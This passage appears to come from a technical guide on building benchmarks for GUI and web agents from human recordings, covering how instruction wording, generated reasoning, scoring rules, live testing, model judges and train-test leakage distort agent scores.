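1. Type "shirt" in the search box, with Enter
2. Tick "Blue" in the colour filter
3. Sort by price, lowest first
4. Open the first shirt, which costs $18
5. Click "Buy now"

After the search, the page shows 40 shirts in various colours. The recorded answer at step 2 is to tick "Blue", but which other actions would be sensible depends on the instruction.

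| Instruction | Fault | Sensible actions at step 2 | What the test now measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy the cheapest blue shirt" | None | Tick "Blue", or sort by price first | Whether the agent can work out how to narrow the list |
| "Buy a shirt" | Too vague | Open any of the 40 shirts, tick "Blue", or sort | Mostly luck |
| "Search for 'shirt', tick Blue, sort by price and buy the first result" | Leaks the route | Tick "Blue" | Whether the agent can find the controls |
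| "Buy my father a cheap blue shirt for his birthday" | Invents a motive | Tick "Blue", sort, or choose the men's section | Partly whether the agent ignores the father |

If a capable agent were equally likely to pick any of the sensible actions, it would match the recording 50% of the time with the faithful instruction, about 2% with the vague one, 100% with the one that gives the route, and 33% with the one that invents a motive. Real agents don't pick this way, but the wording alone could change the score a lot.

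The vague instruction matters less later in the task. By step 4, the history shows that somebody filtered for blue and sorted by price, so the agent can guess that it should open the first shirt. An average over all five steps would partly hide the problem.

The word "cheapest" is justified here only because the person sorted by price. Without step 3, the recording would show someone buying a blue shirt that happened to cost the least, as in the truck example. "Buy a blue shirt" would then be the safer instruction, and the scorer would have to accept any blue shirt at step 4.

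Some evidence suggests that agents complete more tasks when the instruction reveals the route. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added plans to the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents work on a live desktop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.8% of tasks without a plan, 27.6% with plans by GPT-4o, 28.2% with plans by people, and 30.8% with plans by o3. GPT-4o and o3 wrote their plans from the instructions alone. A route copied from a successful recording might help more, because it has already worked.

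Quality checks can encourage this kind of leak. Yang, Song and colleagues asked annotators whether a person could reproduce the entire sequence of actions from the task description. Of the four shirt instructions, only the one that leaks the route clearly passes this check. A better question would be whether someone following the instruction would get the same result.

### Descriptions and reasoning for each step

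A model that describes a step after the fact can often see what happened next. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) has a model describe the outcome of each action from the screenshots before and after it, such as "clicked and activated the search box". These descriptions are harmless in the history of earlier steps, because the agent can already see the results of those steps, but they shouldn't be in the input for the current step, where they would reveal its outcome.

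In *The Next Screenshot Knows*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how useful the next screen is in training. Their example is turning on "soft wrap" in a text editor. The setting could be under "Edit" or "View", and nothing on the screen shows which until a menu opens. Once the right menu is open, it is easy to explain why that click was correct. They trained phone agents with a "teacher", a copy of the model that received extra information and used it to correct the agent's mistakes.

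| What the teacher could see | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| No training with a teacher | 59.1% |
| The recorded action | 58.6% |
| The action and written reasoning | 60.3% |
| The action, reasoning and next screenshot | 64.7% |
| Only the next screenshot | 66.5% |

This suggests that later screens contain information about apps that the recorded action alone doesn't convey. If a description gives an agent that information during a test, the agent doesn't need to know it already. This wasn't an experiment on leakage, though, because the agents never saw the next screenshot when they were tested.

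Reasoning text has a further problem because the annotator model is usually given the action it has to justify. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier actions with their reconstructed reasoning, the current screenshot and the person's action, and had it write the reasoning behind that action. *UI-TARS* (2025) warns that reasoning written this way may merely fit the action. Its alternative is to have an early version of the agent produce several pairs of reasoning and action without seeing the recorded action, and to keep a pair whose action matches the recording. This tends to leave gaps at the hardest steps, as do filters that drop steps a model can't predict.

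*UI-Mate* describes a compromise in which a teacher model writes the reasoning and a description of each action, using the same system prompt, history and action list that the agent will have. The parameters of the human's action stay fixed, so a bad explanation can't change the recorded answer. Automatic checks then reject text that contradicts the action or relies on privileged information from the annotation. At step 4 of the shirt task, "I'll open the second shirt" should fail because it contradicts the action, and "the marked target is the first shirt" should fail because it mentions a mark that the agent can't see.

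As with GUI-Odyssey's generated step instructions, a fluent explanation of a mistaken click could still pass both checks. *UI-Mate* does not report how much text the checks reject or how many faults they miss.

Yang, Wu and colleagues instead gave the annotator model the recorded action only as a reference, and the model could choose a different one if there was a good reason. A second model then drew a box around the target that the text described, and they kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box. In a test, however, a disagreement is a reason for a person to check the recorded answer, as with the model-written corrections to AndroidControl.

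A benchmark that scores only actions doesn't need reasoning text at all, so the builder can avoid these problems by leaving it out.

### Labels for success and failure

Most human recordings show successes, so a builder who wants to test whether a model can recognise failure has to find or make failed examples. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, made them by changing the instruction. GPT-5.2 used part of a valid recording to write a task that was plausible on those screens but didn't match what the person did, and noted the step at which the mismatch became clear. For the shirt recording, it might write "buy the cheapest green shirt". People checked the results, and every mismatched example in an audited subset passed.

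A judge model trained on these pairs and on agent runs reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. But the synthetic failures are like buying a blue shirt when asked for a green one, which is a different kind of failure from filling the basket and forgetting to pay. GPT-5.2 also wrote the instructions for all the synthetic failures, while the successes keep their original ones, so a judge could learn to recognise GPT-5.2's writing. A simple check is to give the judge only the instructions. Its accuracy on a balanced set should then be no better than 50%.

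Builders can also reuse a failed recording by writing a new request that it fulfils perfectly. *AgentHER* (2026) does this for agent runs, using GPT-4o-mini to write the request. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, then accepts the request only if the evidence in the run supports every claim. If someone looked for a blue shirt in medium, found none and gave up, the new request might be "check whether this shirt comes in medium". This makes the recording usable, but the task is now a lookup instead of a purchase.

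### Turning recordings into quiz questions

GAE-Bench used recordings to make search questions, with a generated description for every screen. Shi and colleagues made a quiz of 3,483 questions from more than 40,000 screenshots and 400 trajectories, which include human recordings from GUI-Odyssey, runs by UI-TARS agents, and frames from YouTube tutorials.

For questions about what is on a screen, people wrote examples, GPT-5 wrote more, and Qwen2.5-VL helped remove those that a model could answer without the picture. People then checked the rest. The best models got between 83% and 88% of these right. The other questions use the order of events in a recording:

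| Question | Where the wrong options come from | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which screen follows this action? | The screen before, and similar screens from the same recording | 76.6% |
| What type of action connects these two screens? | The platform's other action types | 76.8% |
| Where was the click, or what was the text? | Nearby elements, added typos, reversed drags | 60.3% |
| Is the task complete? | "Yes", "no" and "unknown" | 67.6% |
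| In which order do these steps go? | The same steps, shuffled | 95.5% |

The answers to most of these questions come automatically from the recording, which shows what the person did and what happened. However, a model that sees the screens before and after an action only has to explain the change, whereas an agent has to choose the action without seeing its result. A high score on questions that show both screens is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose actions.

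The answer key can also be wrong. To make some of the unfinished tasks, Shi and colleagues removed the last screenshot from successful recordings. That works if the last screenshot shows the task being completed, such as an order confirmation. But if the person changed a setting and then went back to the home screen, the shortened recording still shows a completed task, so the "unfinished" label is wrong. Ordering questions can also have more than one right answer, since the shirt buyer could have sorted by price before ticking "Blue".

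Filtering questions with a model can distort that model's score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 17.0% of the completion questions right, half of what random guessing would give. The filter may be part of the reason. If the model tends to answer "yes" when it has no pictures, the filter removes questions whose answer is "yes", and the model then does badly on the remaining questions.

### Risks with evidence and risks without

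Hindsight leakage into instructions is well documented. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* found that models, when inferring goals from recordings, named things the user couldn't have known in advance. For example, a request to read recent news about Apple stock became a request to read a specific article. In a shopping task, Gemini gave a gaming headset's full product name, including its colours and compatible consoles.

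This can make a test easier or harder. Suppose the model names the $18 shirt, so the instruction becomes "buy the Harlow Oxford shirt in navy". At step 4, the agent only has to find those words on the page. But at step 1, a sensible agent would search for "Harlow Oxford", and the recorded answer is a search for "shirt". None of these experiments measured the net effect on a benchmark's score.

The truck example and the 94% agreement on AITZ are evidence that errors repeat. If annotators or models always assume that people buy the cheapest item, a larger sample of recordings won't average the error out. Agents that make the same assumption will also score higher than they should.

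Models also differ in style. GPT-4 Turbo began 12% of its task descriptions with "Navigate", while Gemini's were more detailed. Yang, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 wrote substantially different reasoning for the same kind of data.

The benchmarks discussed here don't show that a model does better on instructions in its own style, though this is plausible. Qwen2.5-VL wrote the drafts for GUI-Robust, and its 72-billion-parameter version got 57.0% of actions right on normal tasks, compared with 56.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 wrote the plans behind the ordering questions in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, but GPT-5-Chat scored 91.3% on those questions, behind five other models. Neither benchmark has a version annotated by another model for comparison, and multiple-choice questions leave little room for style to matter.

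### Checks before release

For step descriptions and reasoning, the builder can withhold later screens from the annotator model. This doesn't work for the task instruction, because nobody can infer the goal from the first screen. Instead, a reviewer who sees only the starting screen can mark every detail in the finished instruction that a user couldn't have known or wanted at that point. "Blue" and "cheapest" would pass, but "Harlow Oxford" probably wouldn't. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* makes a similar distinction in its guidelines, which required annotators to assume that users know what a site is for but not what it currently contains.

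The builder should store generated text alongside a person's instruction, without overwriting it, and record the annotator model and prompt in the provenance field. When a recording has both a human and a generated instruction, the builder can score agents with each. The builder can also test an annotator model on recordings with known instructions before using it on recordings that have none.

People should review a random sample from every source, and they need more than 47 seconds per task. As in a label audit, they should write their own instruction for each recording before reading the generated one. They can then check separately whether the recording completes the task and whether the instruction omits a condition, reveals the route, or states a purpose that no action supports. A single accuracy figure would combine faults that make the test harder with faults that make it easier.

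Finally, to find out whether models favour their own text, two models can each write instructions for the same recordings and then take both versions of the test. Let $s_{XY}$ be model $X$'s score on instructions by model $Y$. The combined advantage that the two models get from their own text is

$$(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA}).$$

Suppose model A scores 60% on its own instructions and 54% on model B's, while model B scores 57% on both. A scores six points higher on its own instructions and B scores the same on either set, so the sum of the two differences is six points. If A's instructions were simply easier, B would also have scored higher on them and the two differences would cancel out. A would appear three points better than B on a test with only A's instructions, and three points worse on a test with only B's.

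## Scoring correct actions that the human did not take

Even when a step has a clear instruction, a good screenshot and a correct recorded action, an agent may choose a different action that works just as well. In the clothing-shop example, the person buying the cheapest blue shirt searched for "shirt", ticked "Blue", sorted by price and opened the first result. An agent could depart from these steps in four ways without making a mistake.

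| What differs | Example | What the recording lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The element | Clicking the shirt's photo instead of its name | Possibly the address that each link leads to |
| The order | Sorting by price before ticking "Blue" | The page after sorting but before filtering |
| The route | Opening "Men", "Shirts" and "Blue" from the menu instead of searching | Every page on that route |
| The end state | Buying another blue shirt that also costs $18 | That shirt's page and everything after it |

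An offline test can still credit a single action of any of these kinds, because the next item shows the screen from the human's recording regardless of the agent's answer. It can't check whether the agent would have finished the task in its own way.

*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* manually analyzes the actions marked wrong in a run of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 168 Mind2Web samples (the percentages imply 79 such actions). Of these, 39.2% were reasonable, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category to buy Nike shoes, and another 11.4% used filters differently or in a different order. About half of the actions marked wrong were therefore defensible, at least for this 2024 model on this sample. Only 21.5% were failures of reasoning. Most of the rest were mix-ups between similar elements, and 7.6% looked like faults in the dataset.

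### Another element with the same effect

Mind2Web's accepted answers are supposed to include the elements inside a button. *ScribeAgent* (Shen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that many included only the outermost element. Its web agent, trained on how-to guides that people had recorded at work, often chose the text or icon inside the right button and got no credit. It also chose duplicates of the correct element elsewhere on the page. In addition, it clicked text fields before typing in them, while Mind2Web expects typing straight away.

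They made three changes to the scoring. It accepted the children and grandchildren of a correct element. It also accepted any element with the same HTML tag (its type, such as link or button) and the same text. Finally, they converted the agent's clicks on text fields into typing actions. These are the results for their larger model when it had to name an element from the whole page:

| Test split | Right element, original rule | Right element, new rule | Steps right, original rule | Steps right, new rule | Tasks right, original rule | Tasks right, new rule |
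|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 38.0% | 58.0% | 35.6% | 52.0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Cross-website | 34.1% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 59.8% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Cross-domain | 39.4% | 62.0% | 37.3% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

The cross-website split went from the hardest under the original rule to the easiest under the new one. Shen and colleagues report an average increase of 8% in task success and element accuracy, but that figure fits only task success. Element accuracy rose by about 25 points on average across their two models.

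Accepting child elements added less than a point when the paper tested that change alone, which it did only in the version where the agent's choice is matched to a shortlist. The matching program already replaced a child with its listed parent, so there was little left to gain. In the whole-page version, the paper made all the changes at once, so the effect of accepting child elements can't be separated from the rest.

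Converting clicks into typing presumably accounts for the rise of 9 to 17 points in operation F1, since that measure ignores which element the agent chose. But a click comes with no text, and Shen and colleagues don't specify what text the converted action contains. If a scorer copied the text from the recorded answer, the agent would get credit for words it never produced. It is safer to accept the click, add it to the history, ask the agent for its next action on the same screenshot, and check what it types.

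Accepting any element with the same tag and text is even riskier, because a page of 40 shirts may have 40 "Add to basket" buttons, each for a different shirt. Shen and colleagues do not report checking how many wrong actions their rule accepted.

The click comparisons in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, which can reveal a faulty target box, can also score agents without relying on labels. Let $o(s,p)$ be the outcome of clicking point $p$ when the page is in state $s$, and $o_b$ the usual outcome of clicking inside the target's box $b$. The acceptable points are

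$$E(s,b) = \{p : o(s,p) = o_b\}.$$

Ordinary scoring instead counts a click as correct if it lands inside the box $b$. It therefore rejects correct clicks that land in $E(s,b)$ but outside $b$, and accepts clicks on any part of $b$ that does nothing.

An outcome may be the address the browser tries to open, a new window, an attempt to change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change, or nothing. The experiments used two self-hosted sites: Gitea, a code-hosting site, and Oscar, a demonstration shop. On Gitea, 17.7% of working targets had acceptable points outside the box or useless areas inside it. On Oscar, 31.2% did, mostly because a product's picture and title opened the same page.

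Three models that specialise in or are good at locating elements were then tested on both sites. Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, about one in five on Gitea and one in three on Oscar had the intended effect. Accepting these clicks raised each model's accuracy by about two points. When another model rewrote the instructions as requests a user might make, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points on Gitea and 6.2 to 8.4 on Oscar.

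The Gitea results also show why matching text is risky. For 494 test items, the instruction fitted several elements on the page. In 193 cases the matching elements did the same thing, but in 301 they did different things. GTA1-7B, one of the three models, achieved the right outcome on all of the 193 items and on 34% of the 301. If all its other clicks on the 301 items landed on an element with the right label, text matching would add 127 correct clicks to its score and 199 wrong ones. (The instructions gave only the element's type and text, so the model couldn't tell the copies apart. An agent that knows the whole task should choose better.)

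Comparing outcomes can also give wrong results. In Gitea, the "Delete" links for different issue labels all open the same confirmation dialog, so the program treated them as equivalent even though each deletes a different label. A manual check of 30 targets where the box and the outcomes disagreed found two false alarms, including this one.

People can judge rejected clicks from screenshots when nobody can run the page. An audit of ScreenSpot-v2, a popular test of locating elements, found that 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web pages were correct, compared with about 1% on phone and desktop screens. Web pages often repeat a link, while phone and desktop controls usually appear only once. The share was 20.6% for clicks by the three strongest models and 2.9% for clicks made only by smaller models, so strict scoring penalizes stronger agents more. Counting the correct clicks reduced UI-Venus-1.5-8B's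 lead over GTA1-7B from 2.9 to 1.7 points.

### Equivalent elements that stored pages hide

For Mind2Web's stored pages, *Right Click, Wrong Box* uses the page code to find equivalent elements instead of executing clicks. It found them for only 1.3% of 4,838 click steps, far below the rates on Gitea and Oscar. This doesn't show that real websites have fewer duplicates, because the released Mind2Web pages are missing almost all element attributes, including link addresses. A program can still match a label to its checkbox or text field and count the two as equivalent, but it can't tell from the code that a shirt's photo and name open the same page.

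On the 85 Gitea pages where the program's results were most repeatable, 774 of 4,436 targets (17.4%) disagreed with their boxes. Duplicated links affected 566 of these targets, and labels attached to a control affected 86. If Gitea's pages had been saved the way Mind2Web's were, only the label cases, 1.9% of all targets, would still be detectable. Even sites full of duplicated links might therefore produce a figure of 1.3%. That figure is a lower bound, and the true rate on Mind2Web's sites is unknown.

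On the steps where an equivalent is visible, scoring by outcome made a large difference. When the models received the task and the earlier actions, their accuracy was 12.6 to 20.3 points higher than under the box rule. Over the whole test the largest gain was only 0.26 points, since

$$1.3\% \times 20.3 \approx 0.26.$$

If 15% of the steps had an equivalent, and each gained as much as these did, the overall scores would rise by two to three points. This is a rough guess, because agents may treat duplicated links differently from labels. A builder who wants a better estimate could look for the missing addresses in Mind2Web's raw page copies, or save them when recording new tasks.

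### The same steps in another order

When someone sets three filters, the order usually doesn't affect the results. Suppose an agent is given the human's previous actions at each step and picks one of the remaining filters at random. It has a one-in-three chance of matching the human's first step, a one-in-two chance of matching the second, and is certain to match the third. On average it would match 61% of the steps, and it would match all three only one time in six, even though none of its choices was a mistake.

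*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* describes a simple way to find correct actions that the human did not take at a given step. If an element that the person used later in the task is already on the current page, using it now may be a valid alternative. The method identifies elements by short CSS selectors, which describe their location in the page's code, and accepts the later action if the order doesn't affect the result. On 90 Mind2Web tasks with 490 actions, this improved agents' performance by up to 8.3%.

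The condition about order matters because many elements are on the page before the agent should use them. In the flight example, the "Search" button is there from the first step, but clicking it before entering the cities is a mistake. A builder can use the selectors to propose alternatives and have a person approve them.

Accepting later steps can also give an agent credit twice for the same action. Suppose the recorded answer is to tick "Blue", but the agent sorts by price, which the human did next, and the scorer accepts it. The next item shows the human's page, with "Blue" ticked and the shirts still unsorted, and the agent sorts by price again. It gets full marks on both steps without showing that it can use the colour filter. A scorer could prevent this by crediting each recorded action only once. The second answer is still sensible on the screen the agent sees, so leaving that item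 unscored is fairer than marking it wrong.

A recording doesn't include screens that the human never visited. A task with $k$ independent filters has $2^k$ possible combinations of filters already set, but one person's recording includes only $k+1$ of them. With three filters, the recording has four of the eight pages an agent might need.

### Several answers and several routes

Builders can also ask people to list alternative actions. For *OpenCUA*'s offline benchmark, made from 100 AgentNet tasks, annotators added several valid actions for a step by hand. MobiBench does something similar for phone agents and, according to *Right Click, Wrong Box*, shows that accepting a single path underestimates task success. These lists can include a different element, order or route. However, annotators may not think of every sensible action, and the next screenshot still comes from the original recording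 even if the agent chooses a different valid action.

An agent can continue along its own route without a live app only if the benchmark has stored screens for that route too. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Mobile3M, a graph of about 3.1 million screens from 49 phone apps, in which each node is a screen and each link is an action that leads from one screen to another. The agent starts at one node, and each action determines which stored screen it sees next. It can take any stored route to an acceptable final screen, up to a limit of 20 or 25 steps.

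To build the graph, the builders must decide when two screens are the same. They merge screens that have similar pixels and available actions, or whose buttons have the same values, so the results of the same search in two browsers can count as one milestone. This also allows more than one end state. Searches are harder to handle because nobody can store the results of every possible query. The benchmark has a fixed list of queries and treats all others as invalid, so an agent that searches for "navy shirt" may fail because only "blue shirt" is on the list.

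Xu and colleagues tested each agent both ways, once against a single path with the correct history supplied, and once moving freely through the graph. These are some of the results for GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max on the simpler tasks:

| Agent software and model | Tasks right, single path | Tasks right, several paths |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent-v2 with GPT-4o | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| AppAgent-v1 with GPT-4o | 18.5% | 19.8% |
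| Mobile-Agent-E with Qwen-VL-Max | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| AppAgent-v1 with Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5% | 12.6% |

Success was higher with several paths in 21 of the 30 comparisons between the two modes and lower in seven. Xu and colleagues see the usual increase as a sign that the multi-path mode better reflects what a model can do. But an agent always sees the correct history with a single path, while in the graph it continues from its own earlier mistakes. The difference in scores therefore combines the benefit of more routes with the harm from earlier mistakes. To separate the two effects, a builder could let agents move through a graph that contains only the original path and its wrong turns, then add the other routes.

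Mobile3M's screens came from automated exploration, and models wrote the instructions afterwards, so it isn't a benchmark of human recordings. Merging human recordings into a similar graph requires many people to have used the same app. Android in the Wild may be suitable because it has about 2,000 recordings for each of its 306 Google-app instructions. Mind2Web has about 20 tasks per website, so its graph would have few branches.

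### Checking milestones on live websites

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) moved Mind2Web tasks to live websites, where an agent can take any available route. They annotated each task with "key nodes", milestones they considered necessary on every route. For the task of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, the key nodes are opening the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre, and sorting by popularity. An agent can filter and sort in either order.

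The resulting dataset, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 per task. To check a key node, the scorer looks at the page's URL, the element that the agent used, or the element's value. It can require an exact match, look for specific text, or use a language model to judge whether the meaning matches. Pan and colleagues preferred URLs where possible because they are less likely to change when a site moves its buttons. A URL that contains "colour=blue" can show that a filter is on regardless of how the agent set it.

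WebCanvas defines the completion rate as the share of key nodes that an agent reaches, and counts a task as successful if the agent reaches all of them. In 2024, its best agent, which used GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes and succeeded on 23.1% of the tasks in the test set.

Checking only the final page wasn't enough on 58 of the 104 test tasks, because reaching the last key node didn't show that the agent had completed the task. For example, the page for an $18 blue shirt doesn't show whether the agent compared prices or clicked a shirt at random.

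However, an annotator may mark a step as a key node when the task can be completed without it. If sorting by price is a key node, an agent that finds the cheapest item by reading all 40 prices fails. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can overlook valid routes. They also discarded 142 of the 780 sampled tasks because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. Tasks with many possible routes are probably overrepresented among those discarded, so the benchmark may leave out some of the variety it was meant to allow.

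The rule can also be too generous. An agent that sets the colour filter, earns the point and later removes the filter has still visited every key node. For tasks where the final page shows the conditions, checking that they all hold at the end would prevent this.

### The same agents offline and live

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on the same 90 Mind2Web tasks, both offline and on live websites. They updated old dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. In the live test, a person watched each run and judged whether it succeeded. The results are from early 2024, so they are useful for comparing the two kinds of test rather than for judging current agents.

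| Agent | Offline, every step matches | Offline, one mismatch allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 4 tasks | 22 tasks | 8 tasks |
| GPT-4, text only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| SeeAct, with people locating the elements | 12 | 25 | 46 |

SeeAct completed 34 tasks live but matched the whole human recording on only three. Flan-T5-XL outperformed text-only GPT-4 offline but did worse live. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between live and offline results to the many possible plans for each task. However, live agents can also recover from real mistakes, so the difference overstates how many correct actions the offline test rejected.

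Allowing one mismatch per task doesn't solve the problem, because it credits Flan-T5-XL with 14 more tasks than it completed on live websites and SeeAct with 23 fewer. Flan-T5-XL was trained on recordings from the same dataset, so its single mismatches were presumably more often real errors. The allowance treats those errors the same as a harmless change in the order of actions.

Pan and colleagues saw a similar reversal on 40 tasks. MindAct, the fine-tuned agent from the original Mind2Web project, got 44.3% of steps right offline, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. In live testing, MindAct reached 25.5% of the key nodes and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The number of completed tasks is less informative, since MindAct completed three and GPT-4 completed four. The sites had also changed since MindAct's training, which would have lowered its live score even if the two tests had judged actions equally well.

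### What live testing costs

A live website can change before the results are published. About a year after Mind2Web came out, Pan and colleagues found that 96 of the 780 tasks they sampled no longer worked. In the three months after they built Mind2Web-Live, seven more tasks expired and the recorded routes of another 11 changed. Checking and repairing a task took about half as much human work as annotating it.

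*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 sampled Mind2Web tasks were invalid or had outdated recordings. The team built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. It combines 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones. They plan to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will then come from partly different tasks.

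Results can also depend on where the test runs. With the same software and GPT-3.5 version, Pan and colleagues got success rates of 16.5% from a server in the United States, 8.7% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. Perhaps the sites showed different pages or blocked some visitors. A laboratory that compares its own agent with a published score should therefore rerun the older agent on the same machine as its own.

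Some tasks are unsuitable for live tests because they would have real effects. Zheng and colleagues excluded tasks that required logging in, and had people stop agents from placing orders. A live test of the shirt task would have to end before the purchase, but a recording can include the final click. Live runs are also slow. Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, took up to 44 minutes on the harder Online-Mind2Web tasks.

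Someone also has to decide whether each run succeeded. Xue and colleagues had at least two people judge every run, with a third to settle disagreements. To save this work, they developed an automatic judge. A language model first lists the requirements in the instruction, such as "blue" and "cheapest". It then picks the important screenshots and decides whether the agent met every requirement. The judge accepts any route and any suitable end state. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs.

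That figure doesn't show which way the judge errs, but the published scores are enough to work it out. Let $h$ be an agent's success rate according to people, $j$ its rate according to the judge, and $g$ the share of runs on which they agree. The shares of all runs that the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects are

$$\frac{(1-g)+(j-h)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(1-g)-(j-h)}{2}.$$

Dividing these by the numbers of failed and successful runs gives the error rates in the last two columns below.

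| Agent | Judge's model | Success, people | Success, judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | o4-mini | 30.7% | 30.0% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | o4-mini | 56.3% | 47.3% | 10% | 24% |
| Operator | o4-mini | 61.3% | 58.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Operator | GPT-4o | 61.3% | 71.8% | 37% | 6% |

SeeAct's score is almost exact only because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The judge scored Claude more harshly than Operator, which widened Operator's lead from five points to 11. Changing the judge's model from o4-mini to GPT-4o raised Operator's score by 13.5 points.

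If $\alpha$ is the share of failures that the judge accepts and $\beta$ the share of successes that it rejects, a corrected success rate is

$$h = \frac{j-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This correction works only if the error rates apply to the agent being scored. Using Claude's error rates to correct Operator's judged score would give 73%, whereas people found 61%. Each new agent therefore needs a sample of human-judged runs.

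These agents are out of date, but the problem gets worse as scores rise. *HyWe* lists GPT-5.5 at 74.7% on Online-Mind2Web. If a judge disagrees with people on 15% of runs while the agent fails on 25%, a difference of a few points between two agents may come from the judge.

Rules are not necessarily more accurate than a model judge. Xue and colleagues also tested their judge on runs from five other web benchmarks. People agreed with 83.8% of the successes accepted by the benchmarks' own rules and 82.0% of those accepted by the judge with o4-mini. These figures don't measure how many successes each method missed.

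### Measuring both kinds of scoring error

Every change that accepts more correct actions can also let in wrong ones, so a higher score doesn't show that the new rule is better. Take an agent that acts correctly on 600 of 1,000 steps, and two ways of scoring it:

| Rule | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Correct but rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded element only | 495 | 5 | 105 | 50% |
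| Any element with the same tag and text | 590 | 90 | 10 | 68% |

The agent's true score is 60%, but the strict rule gives it 50% and the loose rule gives it 68%. The loose rule also inflates the score of an agent that often picks the wrong one of several identical buttons, which could change the ranking.

A builder can estimate the true score by having people judge one random sample of accepted actions and another of rejected ones. If the scorer accepts a share $A$ of all actions, of which a share $w$ is wrong, and a share $r$ of the rejected actions is correct, the corrected score is

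$$A(1-w) + (1-A)\,r.$$

For the strict rule in the table, this is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 60%. The loose rule also gives 60%, with $w$ = 13% and $r$ = 3%. As in a label audit, checking only the failures would miss wrong actions scored as correct.

To decide between the two rules, people only need to review the steps that the rules score differently. Here the loose rule accepts 180 additional actions, of which 95 are correct. The other 85, almost half, are wrong, so the builder should narrow the rule, for example by also requiring that both links lead to the same address.

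The ScreenSpot-v2 audit in *Right Click, Wrong Box* is a useful example of how to review clicks. Reviewers saw the instruction, the screenshot, the target's box and the click, but not which model made the click. They could answer that the screenshot didn't show enough to decide. Two independent reviewers agreed on 98% of a sample of 60 clicks. In the full sample of 360 rejected clicks, 17 remained undecided. Counting these as all wrong or all correct put the share of rejected clicks that were correct between 6.1% and 10.8%. The audit didn't cover accepted clicks, because a screenshot can't show whether part of a button does nothing.

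Builders can also test a scorer before any agent takes the benchmark. They can give it deliberate mistakes that resemble correct answers, such as clicking "Add to basket" for the neighbouring shirt or submitting a search before the form is complete, and check whether it accepts any. To find correct actions that the scorer rejects, they can ask several people who haven't seen the recording what they would do next on each stored screen, then have reviewers remove the answers that wouldn't work. If the scorer rejects 15% of the remaining answers, it will probably reject a similar share of a capable agent's correct actions.

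## Test-set leakage, memorised answers and error bars

If test recordings or close copies of them were in an agent's training data, its score partly measures memory, because even an error-free scorer can't distinguish actions the agent remembered from those it worked out. This is leakage, like a pointer resting on the target or an instruction that gives away the route, but inspecting the test items alone won't reveal it. Merging datasets makes it more likely, because each source was split into training and test data independently of the others.

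### How merged data mixes training and test items

The plainest mistake is to pool the steps of all recordings and pick a random tenth of them for the test. In the flight example, suppose the third step (type Toronto) lands in the test and the fourth (click "Search") in the training data. The history in the fourth item lists the earlier actions, including "type Toronto", so the training data contains the test answer alongside the same instruction. For a test step with $r$ later steps in its task, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is

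$$1 - 0.1^{r},$$

which is 90% with one later step and 99% with two. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites a finding by Kapoor and Narayanan that samples with a common source on both sides of a split are among the most prevalent types of leakage in the fields they surveyed.

Keeping each recording whole prevents this, but different recordings can still show the same task. The standard split of Android in the Wild assigns 80% of episodes to training at random, 10% to validation and 10% to the test. If an instruction has $m$ episodes, the chance that a test episode's instruction also occurs in training is about

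$$1 - 0.2^{m-1}.$$

Even with only two episodes per instruction, 80% of test instructions should also be in the training data. By the counts in *You Only Look at Screens* (2023), the dataset averages 17 episodes per instruction in its General part and 37 in its Install part, so nearly every test instruction in those parts should also be in the training data.

*Android in the Zoo* (2024), which introduced AITZ, found that the training and test sets had almost the same distribution of instructions and called this "a serious problem of data leakage". Cheng and colleagues expected that, because of overfitting, new agent designs and larger models would not improve much on the original split. They divided the data by instruction instead, and *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) still follows their split. *Hi-Agent* (2025) reports much less overlap, with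 six of 96 tasks shared in the General part and five of 96 in WebShopping. But it compared two short lists of instructions rather than the full splits, so its figures don't contradict the other findings.

Rawles and colleagues provided stricter splits from the start. One puts all episodes from Android 13 in the test set. Others group instructions by template, so that "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" are placed in the same set.

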